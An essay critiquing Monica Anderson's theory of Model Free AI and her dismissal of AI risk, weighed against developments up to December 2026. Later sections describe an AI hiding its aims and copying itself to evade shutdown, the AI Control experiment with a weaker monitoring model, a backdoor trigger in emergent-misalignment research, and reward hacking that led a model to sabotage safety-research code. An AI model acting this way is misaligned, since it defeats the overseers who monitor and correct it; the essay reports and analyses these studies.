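Anderson also supports the theory with the success of deep learning. *Experimental Epistemology*, which opened with the essay "Why AI Works" in June 2017 according to Ghost's listing, attributes that success to deep learning being Model Free, meaning that programmers didn't supply a Model of the subject. Anderson (2025), in *ELIZA, SOPHIE, ChatGPT*, illustrates this with SOPHIE, a program that taught US Navy recruits to find faults in a power supply. SOPHIE could discuss voltages and transistors in ordinary English, but only because programmers had written its grammar. A French version would have needed a new dictionary and grammar, while a large language model can learn French from French text with no change to its program.

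Anderson foresaw some of this in *Artificial Intuition*, the website text that a blogger copied in December 2012. Anderson expected intuition-based systems to produce impressive results "on their own" in speech recognition, machine translation, correcting scanned text and searching by meaning, and expected computers of the time or the near future to be able to run them. Learned systems now dominate all of these tasks.

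This was a less daring forecast than it seems today. Speech recognition had relied on statistics learned from recordings since the 1980s, and in 2006, a year before Anderson's website appeared, Google launched a translation service that learned from existing translations. The passage also doesn't mention neural networks. Anderson was right about the general direction, and right that it would lead much further than most people in AI expected.

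Computer vision is better evidence for the theory. Until 2012 the leading programs for recognising objects in photographs usually worked in two stages. Researchers designed formulas to pick out informative features, such as the directions of edges, and a learning program then sorted images by those features, so people still did the Reduction. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a competition with a network that learned its own features from the pixels. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A machine had worked out what matters in a picture better than the experts had, as Anderson said it should.

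Progress in language followed a similar course. Underwood, who studies literature with computers, points out that AI advanced because models learned to imitate huge collections of text and images, not because researchers first discovered a core of intelligence that made every specific skill possible. This fits Anderson's picture of intelligence as accumulated experience.

Being Model Free can't be the whole explanation, though, because neural networks were just as Model Free when they performed poorly. *A History of Large Language Models* (Gundersen, 2025) traces the idea that neural networks generalise from examples back through papers from 1986 to work on artificial neurons in 1943. In 1990 the psychologist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in simple sentences, and it came to represent nouns and verbs differently without being given either category. The main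 changes between Elman's network and ChatGPT were more data and computation, along with better designs for using them.

Anderson partly agrees, writing in the 2025 post that early computers were too small for anyone to imagine Model Free approaches to language. The size of early computers is a good reason why such approaches weren't useful earlier, but she is wrong that nobody could imagine them, as Elman's network shows. Researchers such as Hinton built these methods and defended them for decades when they were unfashionable. If deep learning vindicated anyone, they have a better claim than Anderson, because they also developed the method that worked.

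Anderson set out to avoid that method. Deep learning owes its success to gradient descent and enormous amounts of computation, and Organic Learning uses neither. Anderson could reply that the shared principle matters more than the mechanism, just as people who believed in flight before 1903 were right even if they had bet on flapping wings. But Anderson's theory also covers the mechanism. One of its maxims is that all useful novelty comes from variation and selection, whereas gradient descent instead calculates which way to change each weight. Deep learning supports Anderson's case against hand-written Models, but if anything it counts against the case for Neural Darwinism.

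### Learning first and reasoning later

Anderson also claims that understanding has to come before reasoning. How companies now train language models is a fairly direct test of this. A model first learns to predict text, adjusting its weights after each guess. It then practises on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several step-by-step attempts at each problem, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to correct answers.

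In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had taken a model that had finished the first stage, given it problems without worked solutions, and checked its answers. The model's success rate on a set of American mathematics competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. A network with random weights could not have learned this way, because it would have printed gibberish and almost never reached a correct answer. This is good evidence for Anderson's order. The text-trained network already had an intuition for which steps were worth trying, and practice turned that intuition into something more reliable.

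By 2026 such models were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, a roughly 60-year-old question about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The AI supplied the main idea, and mathematicians verified it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several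 independent checks, in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed it.

These results are hard to reconcile with Anderson's more recent view of language models. Anderson wrote in a 2025 post that they "are in fact not Models" and contain nothing that anyone could meaningfully extract, "Not even grammars." Anderson adds that they have difficulty reasoning because they have no Models to reason about. If so, a system that reasons its way to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis should have Models. If it doesn't, then reasoning doesn't require Models, and Anderson's explanation of the difficulty was wrong.

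There are independent reasons to think the networks do contain Models. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning showed that they could recover much of a sentence's grammatical structure from the numbers inside a language model. Ladyman and Nefdt argue in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that they are, at least for certain aspects of language. Anderson's earlier position, which Podbean's biography of her repeats, was only that programmers shouldn't supply the Models, and it is much easier to reconcile with the proofs.

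In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI doesn't reason as humans do and that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine thought. She may be right on both points, but they matter less for a proof in Lean than for medical advice, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the machine arrived at it.

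Lean belongs to the tradition Anderson left. It applies fixed rules and has no experience or intuition. It can't suggest which idea to try, but it rejects every invalid step, which a learned system working alone can't guarantee. Combining Lean with a learned system fits what Anderson wrote in the website's early years, that some problems need both logic and intuition, but it fits poorly with the later demand that AIs use "nothing but" Model Free Methods. Better reasoning also improves intuition, because when a model practises on checked problems, the results of its reasoning change the weights that produce its next hunch.

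A strict version of "understanding first" fails anyway. In 1996 a program by William McCune called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, by working through logical consequences without learning from experience. Anderson could say of EQP what she says of Mathematica, that people had already reduced the problem to symbols. The same objection limits what the newer proofs can show. Riemann stated his hypothesis precisely in 1859, so Claude did not have to find it in a messy situation. Claude still had to judge which ideas were worth pursuing among a practically endless number of valid but useless steps. That is a judgement of relevance, but people had already decided what the objects and rules were.

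## Why Anderson rejects Friendly AI concerns

On 15 December 2010 Anderson published "Problem Solved: Unfriendly AI" in *h+ Magazine*. She argued that the world is too complex for anyone, however intelligent, to predict very far ahead. She concluded that a machine more intelligent than people would gain much less from its intelligence than the Singularity Institute feared.

About a year later she put numbers on this view for Alexander Kruel, who was emailing questions about AI risk to researchers and posting their answers on LessWrong. Her answers appeared in January 2012 as part of *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, which the forum's page dates to 2011–2013. The same instalment included answers from Kevin Korb, who had taught AI at Monash University, and Richard Loosemore, a lecturer at Wells College in New York State.

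| Question | Anderson | Korb | Loosemore |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI match humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming? (10%/50%/90% chance) | 2020 / 2026 / 2034 | 2050 / 2200 / 2500 | 2015 / 2020 / 2025 |
| How hard is it to go well beyond that? | AI will never significantly out-predict humans in everyday life | Depends on how people build it | Very little difficulty |
| Will AI overwhelmingly outperform humans at research? | Unlikely | Only if it comes from understanding intelligence, not copying brains | Yes, though people may enhance themselves to keep up |
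| Chance of going from human level to vastly superhuman within five years | 0.00% | About 0% for a copied brain, otherwise hard to guess | Near certainty |
| How important is it to research the risks first? | "Not very important" | "The key issue in the ethics of AI" | Essential, but not difficult |
| Chance of human extinction within 100 years from self-modifying AI | 0.00% | No figure, but expects AI to behave reasonably | Rejects the question |

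Anderson also volunteered dates for a program that understands language as well as a 14-year-old: 2014, 2018 and 2022 for the same three probabilities.

Anderson dismissed the danger even though she expected human-level AI soon. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, Kruel interviewed 37 experts, and the 20 who gave dates for all three probability levels had medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070. Anderson's dates were earlier at every level, by nine years at the middle one. Korb, who thought no project was near success, was more worried about the ethics than she was. Her low estimate of the danger was common, since most respondents found extinction implausible. Pat Hayes, who had posed the frame problem with McCarthy, answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." But anyone who expects human-level AI by 2026 and no danger from it needs to explain why AI would stop at that level, or why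 people could control it if it didn't.

### How far extra intelligence helps in an unpredictable world

When Kruel asked about AI "substantially better" than humans, Anderson asked what "better" meant. She held that the purpose of intelligence is prediction, and argued that nobody can predict the everyday world well enough for one intelligence to be far ahead of another. She argued that adding AIs would make prediction even harder, because more competent agents would be reacting to one another.

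This argument has some merit, because where errors keep doubling, even huge improvements in ability improve foresight only slightly. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. A forecaster who halves the error in today's measurements can see two days further ahead. One who makes it a thousand times smaller can see only about 20 days further, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

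However, intelligence has uses besides prediction. People can't say whether it will rain a month from now, but they can build a roof to stay dry either way. A good plan often makes the unpredictable part irrelevant, and finding such plans takes intelligence too.

The argument also compares the AI with a perfect forecaster, but its human rivals would care how it compares with them. A player who wins 55% of independent rounds isn't much better than the opponent, but will win most of 101 rounds about 84% of the time, and most of 1,001 rounds more than 99.9% of the time. Trading, hacking and weapons development all involve repeated contests, although real rounds are rarely independent and a single bad loss can put a player out of the contest. If more AIs make the world harder to predict, they make it harder for people too, and the slower party may lose more from that.

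### Whether an AI could quickly improve itself

Anderson gave rapid self-improvement a 0.00% chance on the grounds that "Reasoning is useless without Understanding". This doesn't really answer Kruel, who had asked about an AI that was already as good as professionals at science and programming. On Anderson's own theory, an AI would need Understanding to be that good.

She gave a better reason when he asked about risk research. To redesign itself, an AI would have to understand what makes a better Understander. Anderson thought machines might eventually learn this, but noted that "Understanding Understanding is uncommon even among humans". She expected advances to be small, slow and easy to control, with diminishing returns outweighing any gains from faster chips. Computers already helped design computers, but people supplied the understanding.

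One of Anderson's own maxims, that all useful novelty comes from variation and selection, makes this premise doubtful. If the maxim is right, a machine could try thousands of changes to a learning program and keep those that worked, without knowing why they worked. Evolution produced human understanding in much this way. The method takes a lot of computation, because someone has to train each new learner before anyone can tell whether it is better, but more computing power can help.

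How much diminishing returns would limit an AI's self-improvement depends largely on how fast they diminish. Suppose an AI's first redesign adds 10 points to its ability on some scale, and each later one adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total stays below 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. If *r* is 0.9, returns still diminish, but the limit is 100. If *r* is 1 or more, growth continues until something such as chips or electricity runs out. Anderson assumed a low *r* without giving measurements.

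METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. On coding and optimisation, which make up a good part of AI research, they usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

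The "brick walls" Anderson predicted haven't appeared yet. People still direct the research and companies have kept spending more on it, so this isn't the same as AI improving itself. But hardware doesn't explain most of the progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Better algorithms are roughly what Anderson would call a better Understander, and researchers found them faster than she expected.

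Researchers still disagree about what comes next. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan come closer to Anderson in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence, and expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. Their view is a defensible version of her scepticism, but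 Anderson's 0.00% is very hard to defend when Erdil, who is on the slower side of the debate, puts the chance at about 20%.

### Pitchforks and last year's AI

Anderson argued that if a dangerous AI did appear, people could unplug it "sooner or later", even if someone had designed it to be unstoppable, because any intelligence acting on incomplete information must sometimes make mistakes. In her view, ten people with pitchforks, helped by ten copies of the previous year's leading system, "can always unplug the latest model AI".

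The premise is sound. No machine can know everything relevant about the world, so even a superintelligence would make mistakes. But a mistake that comes "sooner or later" may come too late. If an AI that is hiding its aims has a 1% chance each day of giving itself away, it has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of staying hidden for 100 days and about a 3% chance of staying hidden for a year. The people watching it are fallible too, and if they notice only one slip in ten, its chance of getting through the year rises to about 69%. It might also use that time to copy itself onto other computers, and then the people with pitchforks would need to find every copy.

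The ten older AIs are the most interesting part of the proposal, and safety researchers have since tested something similar. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs and try to slip hidden flaws into them. The weaker GPT-3.5, which they assumed they could trust, checked the work, and human experts could make a small number of checks. This combination worked substantially better than simpler safeguards, which shows that weaker AIs can help people control a stronger one.

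How much older AIs can help depends on how far they lag behind the newest ones. At METR's doubling time, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so last year's best AI might be a poor match for this year's. The older AIs also have to side with humans. Companies often train successive models with similar data and methods, so a flaw in the newest model may also be present in its predecessors. Anderson's plan works only if someone has aligned last year's AI, so it depends on alignment research, which she considered unimportant.

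Unplugging a rogue AI also doesn't stop people from using an obedient one to cause harm. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. Anderson's argument is open to his criticism that many people have mistakenly dismissed the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible.

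### What 0.00% means

A LessWrong commenter asked why Anderson had given a probability of 0.00%, saying he wouldn't go that low even for the claim that God created the universe 6,000 years ago. Another replied that she presumably wrote 0.00% rather than 0% because she had rounded to the nearest 0.01.

Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a forecaster who starts at exactly 0% can't consistently change their mind, whatever happens. That would be an odd position for someone who thinks all intelligences are fallible.

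If she was rounding, she meant less than 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, which is still extremely confident. Suppose extinction could happen only if all three of her arguments failed, and she was 90% sure of each. If their errors were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 0.1%, which is 20 times too high. She would need to be about 96% sure of each to get below 1 in 20,000. Extinction wouldn't be certain even if all three failed, which lowers the probability. But the arguments aren't really independent, which raises it, because they all assume that no AI can get far ahead of people.

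Even a risk just under 1 in 20,000 would not be negligible. With 8 billion people alive, it would mean almost 400,000 expected deaths, which would easily justify some research.

### How the forecasts look in December 2026

Anderson's forecasts about language were fairly accurate. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, close to the date by which she was 90% confident that a program would have a teenager's understanding. Her median estimate of 2018 was about four years early, and sceptics can still dispute whether these programs "Understand", but few people in January 2012 would have come as close. She also said that such an AI would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025.

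Her median of 2026 for AI as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming also looks good, and much better than the group's 2035. METR's results support it for programming, and the year's proofs support it for mathematics. The forecast is less clearly right for experimental science and non-software engineering, where much of the work involves physical equipment and results that a computer can't check. Loosemore's 90% chance by 2025 was too confident, and Korb's median of 2200 already looks very late.

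Anderson's predictions were least accurate about what would happen after AI reached that level. She thought AI was unlikely to overwhelmingly outperform people at research because "Reduction is very difficult". The year's proofs are evidence against this in mathematics, although people had already done the Reduction there, and she may still be right about other fields.

Nobody can score the other limits properly. Anderson had in mind prediction in a person's "mundane everyday environment", which is hard to test. If AI has only just reached human level, the five years allowed for it to become vastly superhuman run until about 2031. Humanity's survival so far is no evidence for a risk of 0.00% over one of, say, 5%, because with a 5% risk spread over a century, everyone would very probably still be alive now.

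### From unplugging AI to raising it

In 2012 Anderson argued that a badly behaved AI couldn't get far. By 2023 she was also arguing that AI wouldn't behave badly unless someone made it do so. The summary of her episode of The Futurists lists the claims that malevolent behaviour "must be intentionally programmed" and that alignment is trivial.

Anderson's opponents had never said that AI would be malevolent. In the argument that Caplan answered on Econlib, Yudkowsky said that an AI "is not automatically nice" and would do harmful things by default. *Why ASI Alignment Is Hard* gives the example of a superintelligence that, when asked to make everyone happy, stimulates the pleasure centres of their brains. Anderson can reply that a machine that learned language from human writing would know that people didn't mean this, and today's chatbots are fairly good at working out what people mean. But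 a machine that knows what people want won't necessarily do it. People also want incompatible things, so someone has to decide whose wishes an AI should follow, however well it understands language.

An experiment has since tested the claim about malevolence more directly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying it was insecure. The examples said nothing about harming humanity. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions on unrelated subjects. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. When the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on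 the same code had almost no such effect. The model had apparently learned something about the character of an assistant that secretly writes insecure code.

In another version, the model saw insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. After training, it gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it wasn't. Someone testing the model without the phrase would probably have judged it safe.

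Nobody programmed the model to favour enslaving humans, so a model can behave malevolently without anyone intending it. Anderson could point out that the researchers chose the bad examples deliberately, that most answers were still acceptable, and that the model produced only words, not actions. But Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a more ordinary cause in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned rewards. It learned to cheat, and later tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. Once the researchers had discovered the problem, they could greatly reduce it simply by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable.

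METR's evidence from the industry supports the same conclusion. In its "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report" (October 2026), METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If alignment were trivial, Anthropic should have been able to make a better case. And if time horizons keep doubling every few months, METR's main reason for agreeing will soon no longer hold.

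In 2025 Anderson returned to the subject in two newsletter posts, "It Takes A Species: To Raise An AI" (27 February) and "AI Ethics: Start From Epistemology" (24 March). Raising an AI is a natural idea for someone who thinks intelligence comes from experience. Others who use the same metaphor don't think the problem is trivial. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose building values into a model's development from the start, because they think current methods add them too late and produce models that are "easily misaligned".

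Anderson's reasons for rejecting Friendly AI concerns have changed more than her confidence has. Her 2012 argument was about how powerful an AI could become. "Experimental Epistemology" still lists "All intelligences are fallible" among its principles, but her later argument is mostly about how an AI would behave. Her case depends more on this later argument now that AI has passed some of the limits she expected.
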